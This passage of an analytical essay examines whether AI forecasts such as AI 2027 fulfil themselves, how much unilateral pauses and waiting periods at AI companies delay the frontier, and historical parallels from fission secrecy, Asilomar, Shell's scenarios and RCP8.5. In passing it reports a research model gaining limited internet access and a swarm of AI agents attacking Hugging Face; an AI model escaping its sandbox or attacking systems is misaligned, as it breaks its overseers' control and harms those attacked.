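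The forecaster could also find the correct forecast by trial and error. Publishing 80% produces an actual probability of 40%, publishing 40% produces 60%, publishing 60% produces 50%, and publishing 50% produces 55%. The error halves each time. If the response were stronger, say R(p) = 1 − p, a correct forecast would still exist at 50%, but a forecaster who started at 80% would alternate between 80% and 20% forever.

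Now suppose a government does nothing until the forecast reaches 50%, and then imposes emergency controls that cut the chance of the event from 80% to 20%. No forecast can be correct, because any forecast below 50% is too low and any forecast of 50% or above is too high. A plan triggered by a published probability would create this kind of jump, which is a good reason to tie triggers to observed events instead.

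Even with the jump, a forecaster can match the average forecast to how often the event happens by choosing between forecasts at random. If a coin toss decides between publishing 49% and 51%, the average forecast is 50%, and the event happens half the time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a much more general version, in which randomised forecasts can pass many stricter tests of calibration however abruptly people respond. This has limited use for AI because each forecast in the example is still 31 points away from the real chance, and because the method depends on learning from repeated outcomes, whereas AGI will arrive only once.

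The 1954 result also has practical limits. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. A correct number may therefore exist that no one can find. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled markets under uncertainty and found that a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

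The direction of the response is often unclear as well. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues discuss how voters may respond to polls by moving toward the leading party or toward a trailing one. An AI forecast could plausibly cause opposite reactions at once by hurrying companies and alarming regulators.

### An accurate forecast can still do harm

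Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when institutions began to act on their models' predictions. If a model predicts that a patient will develop heart disease, the patient may get treatment that prevents it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data, and they worked out when repeated retraining stops changing the model. The model has then reached "performative stability", meaning that its predictions fit the outcomes that occur when people act on them. The 53% forecast is a simple example of this stability. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes a modified procedure that slows retraining and prevents large changes between versions of a model.

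A stable forecast can still be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining leads to a stable prediction that has the largest error of any available. Perdomo also shows that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

For a governance plan, the more serious problem is that several different forecasts may each be correct if published. Suppose a few AI companies would each prefer to go slowly, but will race if they expect the others to. Publishing a 10% chance of a race might reassure them enough to make 10% correct, while publishing 90% might alarm them enough to make 90% correct. A forecaster with that much influence would be choosing how likely a race is as well as predicting it. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other, though the 90% forecast is far more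 dangerous.

Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Trackers cause bank runs, and hermits help keep traffic moving by avoiding roads they expect to be full. A company that races to develop AI because it expects its rivals to is a tracker, while a donor who funds safety research because nobody else seems likely to is a hermit. Forecasts read mainly by trackers tend to fulfil themselves, so the same scenario could affect companies and charities differently.

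### How an industry turned a forecast into a target

Moore's law is the best-known technological forecast that people set out to fulfil. It began as an observation by Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals. Sarma and colleagues describe how it then became a shared plan, which the American semiconductor industry used as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. This helped companies, investors and governments coordinate years of research. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it progressed more slowly than the law predicted.

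By Biggs's stricter test, Moore's law was closer to a convention than a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the companies knew they were making the forecast come true. The forecast also doesn't fully explain the trend. Moore noticed it before anyone had a roadmap, and no roadmap could have worked if physics had not allowed transistors to keep shrinking.

AI companies could treat AI 2027 in the same way, but probably only parts of it. Better coding systems and bigger data centres are profitable, so a company that expects its rivals to have them by a certain date has good reason to try to match that date. Nobody profits from the ending in which AI kills almost everyone. The scenario could therefore help make its early predictions come true and still lead people to prevent that ending, but planners can't assume that people will react in time.

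### Have AI forecasts changed what people do?

AI 2027 reached a wide audience. Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to its website in the first few weeks and gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Axios' *First look* reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a video about AI 2040, put its readership in the millions.

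It is much harder to show that these readers then acted differently. When an interviewer raised the idea of a pause in 2025, Vance worried that China might not join it. Some people took this as evidence that AI 2027 had not moved Vance away from arms-race language. Others were encouraged that an American vice president had treated a pause as conceivable. Both interpretations are possible, and nobody knows how Vance would have replied if he had not read the scenario.

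In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) called for far more transparency from AI companies and proposed that OpenAI and Anthropic cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from around half to a figure such as 10%. AI 2027 had probably helped make the Senate want to hear from Kokotajlo, its lead author. But much of the testimony was about a recent attack by a swarm of AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and senators might well have held a hearing on that even if they had never read the scenario. Kokotajlo doesn't seem to count on having influence either. He told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that would probably not listen.

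The clearest sign of an immediate reaction comes from financial markets. On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents replace so many office workers that unemployment passes 10% and the American stock market falls 38%. Share prices dipped the next day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. Investors apparently sold even though Citrini had described the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction", in a post that TheStreet quotes.

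The essay was only part of the reason share prices dipped, because investors were already nervous about AI. Fortune (2026) reports that another alarming essay about AI, published earlier that month, had 85 million views on social media. The dip also came nowhere near making the forecast come true. That would require companies to replace workers on a huge scale, which a fall in share prices alone doesn't enable them to do.

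The trading firm Citadel Securities soon published a rebuttal. According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the firm cited an 11% rise in job postings for software engineers over the previous year. It also argued that mass automation would raise the price of computing power until human workers were cheaper for some tasks. The firm mocked the idea that a story on Substack could reveal the future of work when economists struggle to forecast payrolls two months ahead. Investors saw an alarming forecast and a reassuring one within a few days, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of either.

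Expectations affect longer-term investment. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, and that pessimistic ones can reduce investment or make people complacent. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, a company that investors valued at $30 billion before it had made any product. Those investors must have been acting on a belief about the future, but they may have formed it from the founders' reputations or from what AI could already do, rather than from a published scenario.

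In 2025, some prominent forecasters, including Kokotajlo, pushed back their AGI dates. If published timelines were a major cause of investment, investors' enthusiasm should have fallen somewhat, but OpenAI's valuation kept climbing. Investors may have been following company leaders or revenue figures, neither of which had become less encouraging. This is weak evidence that the most detailed public forecasts weren't driving investment.

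Forecasts may have more effect on people who work on AI safety. Some campaigners complain that colleagues abandon promising projects because the benefits would come after the median forecast date for AGI. If so, those colleagues are misreading the forecast. Under the forecast, AGI has an even chance of arriving after the median date, and in that case a project whose benefits come a year after that date may still deliver them well before AGI.

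Critics also worry that predictions of a race between the United States and China make the race more likely, and they have made the same criticism of AI 2040. Merton's example of the two hostile countries shows how this could happen. Each government reads that the other will race, decides that restraint is pointless and speeds up, which confirms the other's fears. The argument is strongest for officials who had not thought much about AI before, because if the first detailed account they read describes China stealing the leading model, they may start by thinking about how to win.

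One argument against this worry is that AI 2027 probably did little to start the race. American officials had treated new technologies as a contest with China for about a decade before it was published, and AI companies compete for customers, staff and investors anyway. Biggs would ask whether these officials and companies would have behaved differently if they had believed that AGI was thirty years away. The companies probably would have spent less, but their belief in early AGI came mainly from their own research, and some of them had announced it before AI 2027 existed. The scenario could still discourage an official from proposing a pause if it convinces them that the other side will certainly refuse.

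### How to grade a warning that people heeded

If the government in the first example intervenes and no disaster follows, the forecaster should be graded on their 40% estimate of the risk with intervention. Comparing the outcome with the published 70% would judge the forecaster too harshly.

One common measure of forecast accuracy, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

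| Forecast | Probability given | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster, overall | 70% | 0 | 0.49 |
| Disaster if the government intervenes | 40% | 0 | 0.16 |
| The government intervenes | 10% | 1 | 0.81 |

The forecaster estimated the danger fairly well but the government's behaviour badly. A planner who saw only the 0.49 would not have known either of these things. One case proves very little about calibration, but scoring the two estimates separately at least shows where the forecaster went wrong.

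This only works if the forecaster published all three numbers in advance. Someone who published only the 70% could explain away any failure by claiming that people had listened. The prophet in Merton's essay does the reverse, taking a disaster that his own prophecy caused as proof of foresight. A forecaster who wants credit for a heeded warning should therefore state beforehand what action would count as heeding it and what that action would change.

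Kokotajlo gave senators a test of this kind. If AI companies slowed down, he said, the trend in their progress toward automating AI research would bend downwards. Anyone with access to the companies' data could look for the bend, but it could have other causes, such as a chip shortage or failed experiments, so graders should also look at companies that had not agreed to slow down. A bend would show that the intervention had slowed progress, but not that the disaster would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had done nothing, so the 73.3% would stay ungraded.

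AI progress in 2025 was slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Kokotajlo told the Senate in September 2026 that the companies had not yet meaningfully slowed down, so by the same test, the slower progress was an error in the forecast and not a result of the team's influence.

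## Can one company, government or person change the predicted path?

If forecasters can predict AI progress without knowing who will be in charge of it, the people in charge may not matter much. The AI 2027 team predicted the growth of computing power in 2025 fairly well, and that forecast barely depended on which company would lead or what its managers would decide. This may suggest, without proving, that a company that slows down, a country that regulates alone or an engineer who resigns will change who builds advanced AI, but not when it arrives.

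A path can be predictable even if one company, government or person could change it. A forecast may be accurate only because the forecaster correctly guessed that nobody would act. A total may also be predictable because many independent outcomes average out. Suppose a million drivers each have a 1% chance of crashing this year, independently of one another. The expected number of crashes is 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 100, so a statistician who knows nothing about any particular driver will usually be within 2% of the right number, even though each driver has a lot of control over whether they crash.

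Too few companies work at the frontier of AI for their individual decisions to average out. If four companies each have an independent 50% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four race is one in sixteen. Once one company decides, that chance rises to one in eight if it races or falls to zero if it slows down.

A better reason to doubt that one actor can do much is that others may replace it. AI companies compete for customers and investors, so if one company withdraws, its rivals may take over its business. Similarly, a company can hire someone to replace an engineer who leaves. If that happens, the withdrawal makes a difference only until the replacement catches up.

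### Why a pause is worth no more than the lead

Suppose the leading company would reach some milestone at time T, and its closest rival L months later. The leader then pauses for d months and the rival carries on as before. The leader now arrives at T + d and the rival at T + L, so the milestone arrives at whichever of those dates comes first. The delay to the frontier is therefore

min(d, L)

If the lead is two months, a six-month pause causes a two-month delay. The table shows the results for other pause lengths with the same lead.

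| Leader's pause | Delay to the frontier | Leader's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1 month ahead |
| 2 months | 2 months | Level with the rival |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months behind |
| 24 months | 2 months | 22 months behind |

After the second month, the pause continues to set the leader back but doesn't delay the frontier any further. A company in second place can't delay the frontier at all by pausing. If several companies pause together, they can delay it by at most their lead over the best developer outside the group. A government that can stop every company in its own country can therefore delay it by at most those companies' lead over the best foreign developer.

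A single company or government could delay the AI frontier only briefly, because leads are short. According to the AI Futures Project's 2026 estimates, the leading American company acting alone could delay it by at most two months, and the American government, with its lead over China, could delay it by about seven months.

The formula assumes that rivals advance at the same speed whatever the leader does, which is doubtful for China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms, so a slowdown in the United States would leave them with less to copy. If that halved their speed, closing a seven-month gap would take them fourteen months. Halving is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on copying.

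A lead in months can also be a poor measure of a country's position. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so the United States could pause, lose some of its lead and then win it back. The advantage makes a pause less harmful to the United States, but doesn't by itself make the pause delay the frontier any longer. Parrack also considers how the United States could lose this advantage, for instance if export controls broke down or if China pooled its computing power and the United States could not.

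### Whether to spend a lead now or save it

Some people think a careful company should save its lead for later, since it can use that lead only once. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that safety measures take time and money that only companies that are ahead can spare. On this view, if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks later.

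Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts of AI 2027, made a fuller version of this case in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises and disputes it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that careful companies, employees and countries should stop work on advanced AI even if others continue. Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore wants to protect the chances of Plan C, in which the more careful companies stay ahead and use their lead for safety work when AI becomes really dangerous.

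Suppose a careful company would reach that dangerous level in month 12 and its rival in month 14. If the company holds its model back until the rival is about to catch up, it has two months to study the model. If it speeds up and reaches the same level in month 9, it has five months, and the public still sees a model like this in month 14. But if the rival speeds up just as much, it reaches that level in month 11. The careful company again has two months for safety work, and everyone else has three fewer months to prepare.

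The plan therefore depends on the rival not speeding up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives a reason to expect that it would. He objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that any company or country that believes it is the good one can follow the same plan. He compares the plan with openly nationalist calls to beat China, which recommend much the same thing in a very different tone. The objection is strong if the competitors respond closely to one another, but weaker if they are already going as fast as they can, because one company's extra effort then can't make the others go much faster.

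### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

Both companies slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026. In August, Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reported that OpenAI was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. (In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores.) OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It restarted after changing its safeguards and, according to its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), now runs frontier training without live internet access.

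Anthropic's measures are closer to a test of whether one company can deliberately change the pace. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what misaligned systems might do once they were more capable. Amodei hoped that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger.

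He set out three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. The second, limiting the rate of progress across companies in democratic countries, would need coordination and in some cases help from governments. The third was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and outside evaluators make a slowdown easier to verify but do not themselves slow progress.

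On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a measure that does slow its model development. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and improve its alignment. Amodei, the CEO, said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

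Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets the period at 60 to 90 days for every frontier company and lets an agency lengthen it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, complains that Anthropic will not adopt the longer period unless its competitors do. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

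### How much delay these measures buy

A day after the announcement, the AI Futures Project published estimates from its forecasting model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates delays to two of the group's milestones, SAR (full automation of AI research) and TED-AI (automation of nearly all white-collar work). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

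| Measure | Lifland's median delay | Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to SAR and 4 weeks to TED-AI | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60–90 days) | About 2 months to SAR and 3.5–5 months to TED-AI | 126 days |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic held back one training run and kept doing research. Its staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models, so the big run will start with methods that are six weeks better. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would let a company keep training a model during its waiting period, partly because better methods would also pile up unused under a ban on training. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates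 the effect of the six weeks, but doesn't suggest that the true delay is anywhere near six weeks.

A waiting period does more because it applies again to each new generation of models. Häggström roughly estimates that 14-day waits would add up to an 84-day delay if six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, and if all progress halts during each wait. Gould and Bostock estimate less than half that delay, because research continues during each wait with the best model the company has already cleared for use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

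How far behind it is depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose AI's contribution to research doubles every D days. A company that has to use models w days old then gets this fraction of the help it would get from its newest model:

2^(−w/D)

If the contribution doubles every 120 days, a model that is 14 days old gives about 92% as much help as the newest, and one that is 60 days old gives about 71%. If the doubling time falls to 30 days during a takeoff, those figures fall to about 72% and 25%. A fixed wait therefore costs a company more as progress speeds up. This helps explain why Lifland's 14-day wait delays the later milestone by twice as long as the earlier one. (The calculation leaves out human researchers and computing power, which would soften the effect.)

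Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and it could slow development in a similar way during an extreme takeoff. If each generation of AI could be built only with help from the previous one, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26, which would slow hardly anyone at today's pace.

Lifland's figures for the 60–90 day rule are optimistic because they assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If the rule covered only large jumps, companies could avoid it by releasing a series of small ones. Under annawang's version, a family of models comes under the rule as soon as any of them is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This would prevent most such avoidance, though somebody would still have to decide what "substantially" means.

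The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same group's models, so their agreement is little evidence that the models are right. Lifland calls the medians for the 60–90 day rule highly uncertain, and METR's findings at Anthropic had recently surprised the group. The size of Anthropic's lead also limits how much it can delay the first TED-AI alone. If a rival were one week behind, a wait that set Anthropic back four weeks would delay the first TED-AI by only one week.

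None of these figures is close to Amodei's extra year or two. Four weeks is about 8% of a year, and even the 60–90 day law would provide less than half a year. Larger delays seem to require limits on computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping the share of computing power that companies use to improve AI capabilities at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company that now spends 64% of its computing power this way would cut that to 19% and use most of the difference to serve customers.

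elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think that a cap works about as well as a waiting period or slightly better, and that the best policy would combine them. The cap slows research immediately, and the wait does more in the long run. Neither would give one company a year by itself. If a company with a two-month lead cut its research that sharply while its rivals did not, the rivals would soon pass it.

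### What the estimates leave out

The estimates treat a company's restraint only as a change to its own research, but Amodei (2026) expects most of the benefit to come from other people's reactions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says Anthropic exists partly to influence the rest of the industry, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

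Some evidence suggests that OpenAI imitated Anthropic in using outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to them in September, and a White House accord then advocated similar steps for the whole industry. By mid-November, OpenAI had announced agreements with four outside organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). But OpenAI had also just had serious safety incidents, which would have given it reasons to invite evaluators even if Anthropic had done nothing. Its August pause came before either of Amodei's essays, so OpenAI could also have influenced Anthropic.

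A small chance of imitation can matter more than the direct delay. Suppose a company with a two-month lead pauses for six months, and there is a probability q that every rival joins it for the whole six months. The expected delay is

6q + 2(1 − q)

If q is zero, the result is two months, as before. It rises to 2.4 months at 10% and four months at 50%. The effect would be much larger if restraint by one company or country made an international agreement more likely. An extra 1% chance of a ten-year delay adds 1.2 months to the average delay, which is more than Lifland's estimate for keeping up the 14-day wait throughout takeoff. But nobody can measure that 1%. Almost any gesture looks worthwhile if we assume it slightly raises the chance of a treaty, and the effect could be negative if the gesture convinced the other side that it could get ahead.

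Imitation can also make the race faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's success encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices. Amodei admits that leading companies have more influence over the others but also speed up the field. He adds that the Race to the Top works to some extent even for a company that is behind, which weakens the case for trying to stay in front.

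In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company test whether others will follow a pause while limiting how much ground it could lose. The company stops its capability research and moves the staff to alignment and products. If nobody else pauses, it resumes. Under the race formula, it would lose at most its lead if it resumed before its rivals caught up, and it would find out whether they were willing to pause. Irving warns that this isn't necessarily easier to ask of a company than a simple pause. The company would have to make decisions based on ambiguous signs of what its rivals intend, and companies don't usually act on that kind of evidence. Agreeing in advance on what counts as following would help.

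The 14-day experiment could matter more than its direct effect suggests, because it could help a legislator argue for a law requiring a 60-day wait. Companies will say such a wait is impractical, and the legislator could point to a company that worked under a shorter one. Lifland also values the experiment as practice. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about negotiating. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. AI 2040 depends on an agreement between the two countries succeeding.

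Individual employees have the least direct effect, because a company can usually replace them within months. Alexander worries that if the most safety-minded people quit, the companies will be less able to carry out Plan C. Mowshowitz thinks that people who quit while raising the alarm clearly achieve something. OpenAI continued without Kokotajlo, for example, but he went on to lead the work on AI 2027 and testify to the Senate. His case is unusual, because the vice president read his work, and most people who leave a company won't have that kind of reach. Employees can have more influence as a group. In July 2026, more than 1,000 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development.

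### Evidence from history

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions depend mostly on the state of knowledge and culture, and much less on any one inventor.

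Ogburn and Thomas's list of discoveries made by more than one person supports the replacement argument, and the race formula fits it well. Without Bell, the world would probably have had a telephone at about the same time. Calculus might have come about ten years later if Newton had not discovered it, since that was roughly his lead over Leibniz. But Ogburn and Thomas did not count the inventions that only one person made, so their list can't show what proportion of inventions would have happened anyway.

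Evidence about political leaders points the other way, at least for some of them. *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, examines 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so if growth changes afterwards, the change of leader is a plausible cause. Comparing ordinary changes of leader would be misleading, because voters and rivals often remove a leader when the economy is doing badly.

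Growth did change more than chance would explain. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest under autocrats, and they found no clear effect in democracies, where other institutions limit what a leader can do. In later work, they found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt.

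These results suggest that one person can matter a lot when few others can overrule them. The head of an AI company may be in that position inside the company, but if the company slows down, competitors may take its customers. By contrast, when a president dies, the successor governs the same country. Jones and Olken's evidence therefore applies better to how a company behaves than to how fast the whole industry moves.

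In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to slow a dangerous technology by himself. He realised that if splitting a uranium atom released enough neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible, so he asked other physicists to keep their measurements secret from Germany. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris did not, and published its results in March and April. Within days of the April paper, two German scientists wrote to their country's war office about nuclear explosives. Szilard was only weeks ahead of the Paris team, so his silence could hardly have delayed the research for longer than that.

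Szilard's later efforts to keep fission research secret went better. In 1940, American physicists and journals began to withhold papers on fission, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists, working with impure graphite, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this set the German project back. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

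Biologists had more success in the 1970s. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to each experiment's risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into binding guidelines for the scientists it funded.

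Eleven people had stopped part of a worldwide field for about seven months. Their success owed a lot to conditions that AI companies don't share. The field was small, its members relied mostly on public money, and almost nobody was making a profit from the technology yet. That changed quickly. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes how the guidelines forced a Harvard team that was trying to make human insulin in bacteria in 1978 to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England. The new company Genentech used DNA that its partners had built chemically, which the guidelines did not cover, and made human insulin first. The rules changed how people did the work and helped decide who finished first, but Genentech still produced human insulin in 1978.

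### Changing the date and changing the outcome

Every estimate of delay in this debate measures when something happens. A company or government usually wants to know whether its choice makes the result better or worse, and a delay does not necessarily improve the result.

A pause can delay superintelligence but also make it more dangerous. Suppose the leader's system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its less careful rival's would have a 30% chance. If the leader is two months ahead and pauses for six, the rival builds superintelligence first, two months later than the leader would have, and the risk triples. Decker and Alexander fear something like this. But if the leader pauses for only one month, it stays ahead, and if it finds and fixes a flaw in that time, it might cut the risk from 10% to 5%.

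Anthropic's six-week delay should be judged partly on this basis. Lifland's estimate of two to three days covers only the delay's effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive, but the company said it wanted the time mainly for security and alignment. If six weeks of security work prevented a theft like the one in AI 2027, it would be worth far more than three extra days, and the estimate would not include that benefit. Outsiders can't tell yet whether the work achieved anything.

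Extra time helps only if people use it well. Amodei says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then, whereas today's models give them plenty to study. Häggström's example of 84 extra days is meant to show that if a delay ends with the same unsafe system, people gain only about three more months of life.

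How much one company can change the outcome therefore depends largely on how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that a year or two of slower progress would help a lot. If he is right, careful work at the leading company could be decisive even if it hardly changes the date. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown. No company has a lead that long, and neither does the United States, so in his view what either does alone matters mostly because it affects whether other countries agree to slow down too.

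## What happened when other policies were built on scenarios?

Nobody can yet check what a slowdown in AI would achieve or whether the later chapters of AI 2027 will come true. In other fields, companies and governments acted on scenarios long enough ago that the results are known.

### From nuclear war to the oil shock

Scenario planning grew out of work on nuclear weapons. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a young analyst at RAND, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use these weapons, according to the business magazine strategy+business. The oil company Shell later adapted Kahn's approach, and its apparent success in the 1973 oil crisis made the method famous.

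Pierre Wack (1985), who led Shell's scenario work, gives the best-known account of it in *Scenarios*. Shell's old planning system looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Wack's team first tried combining obvious uncertainties, such as high or low economic growth, but managers couldn't see how to use the results. So the team studied the oil-exporting countries one by one and asked what each government would want. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but could not usefully spend much more money, so it had little reason to pump as fast as the oil companies hoped. Indonesia needed the money but did not have enough oil. No exporter had both plenty of oil and plenty of use for the revenue, and demand for imports was rising quickly. The team concluded that a disruption was coming, though it didn't know when.

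In September 1972 Shell's planners showed top managers two groups of scenarios, one with a disruption and one without. One of the scenarios without a disruption required what the team called three miracles: explorers had to find large new reserves in every region at once, exporters had to drain their reserves to suit their customers, and nothing could go wrong even though no country had spare capacity. This showed managers how much they had to assume to keep expecting plentiful oil.

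Shell's team identified the cause of the disruption correctly but expected it in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. It came in the autumn of 1973. Good analysis was also not enough to make people act. Wack says that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really preparing for a disruption in the months after the 1972 presentations. Shell also warned the governments of the main oil-importing countries, and concluded that they would react only after the event. The team presented sharper scenarios in 1973, but some managers weren't convinced until the embargo that October.

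Shell's experience is decent evidence that planners can foresee a large change by working out what the main actors want. It is much weaker evidence that scenario planning works in general, since it is one company's story, told by the person who ran the project. Companies whose scenarios misled them have less reason to write about the experience. Former Shell staff wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that the company's scenarios were never really about predicting the future. That may describe their purpose fairly, but it makes the method hard to judge, because people remember 1973 as a success and can excuse any miss as a scenario that was never meant as a prediction.

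### A worst case that became "business as usual"

Climate scientists use emissions pathways to estimate how much the world will warm. In RCP8.5, a pathway published in 2011, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. It stood at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without climate policy, so it was not the likely outcome even in such a world. But many people presented it as "business as usual". In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) partly blame this on poor communication between the energy modellers who built the pathway and the climate scientists who used it.

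The mistake affected estimates that governments use. The energy commentator Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, points out that the US National Climate Assessment estimated the value of climate action by comparing costs under RCP8.5 with those under a lower pathway, RCP4.5. But RCP8.5 assumes a population of 12.3 billion in 2100, compared with 8.7 billion in RCP4.5. Some of the difference in cost could therefore come from the extra 3.6 billion people, a gap that climate policy would not close.

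In *Emissions*, a comment in Nature, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop treating the worst-case pathway as the most likely one. Clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off, so the pathway was becoming less plausible every year. Other researchers had already questioned in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal to follow it.

Defenders of RCP8.5 made different arguments. Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy pointed out in a 2020 reply that total emissions since 2005 had matched the pathway to within 1%. But the main pathways differ little in their early years, so the match was little evidence of how much coal would be used in 2100. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the label "business as usual" but didn't think this changed much of substance. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the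 'business as usual' story is misleading*, was more worried about how people would use the criticism. A newspaper column that he considered highly dismissive of rapid emissions cuts had relied on an earlier article by Hausfather that made a similar criticism.

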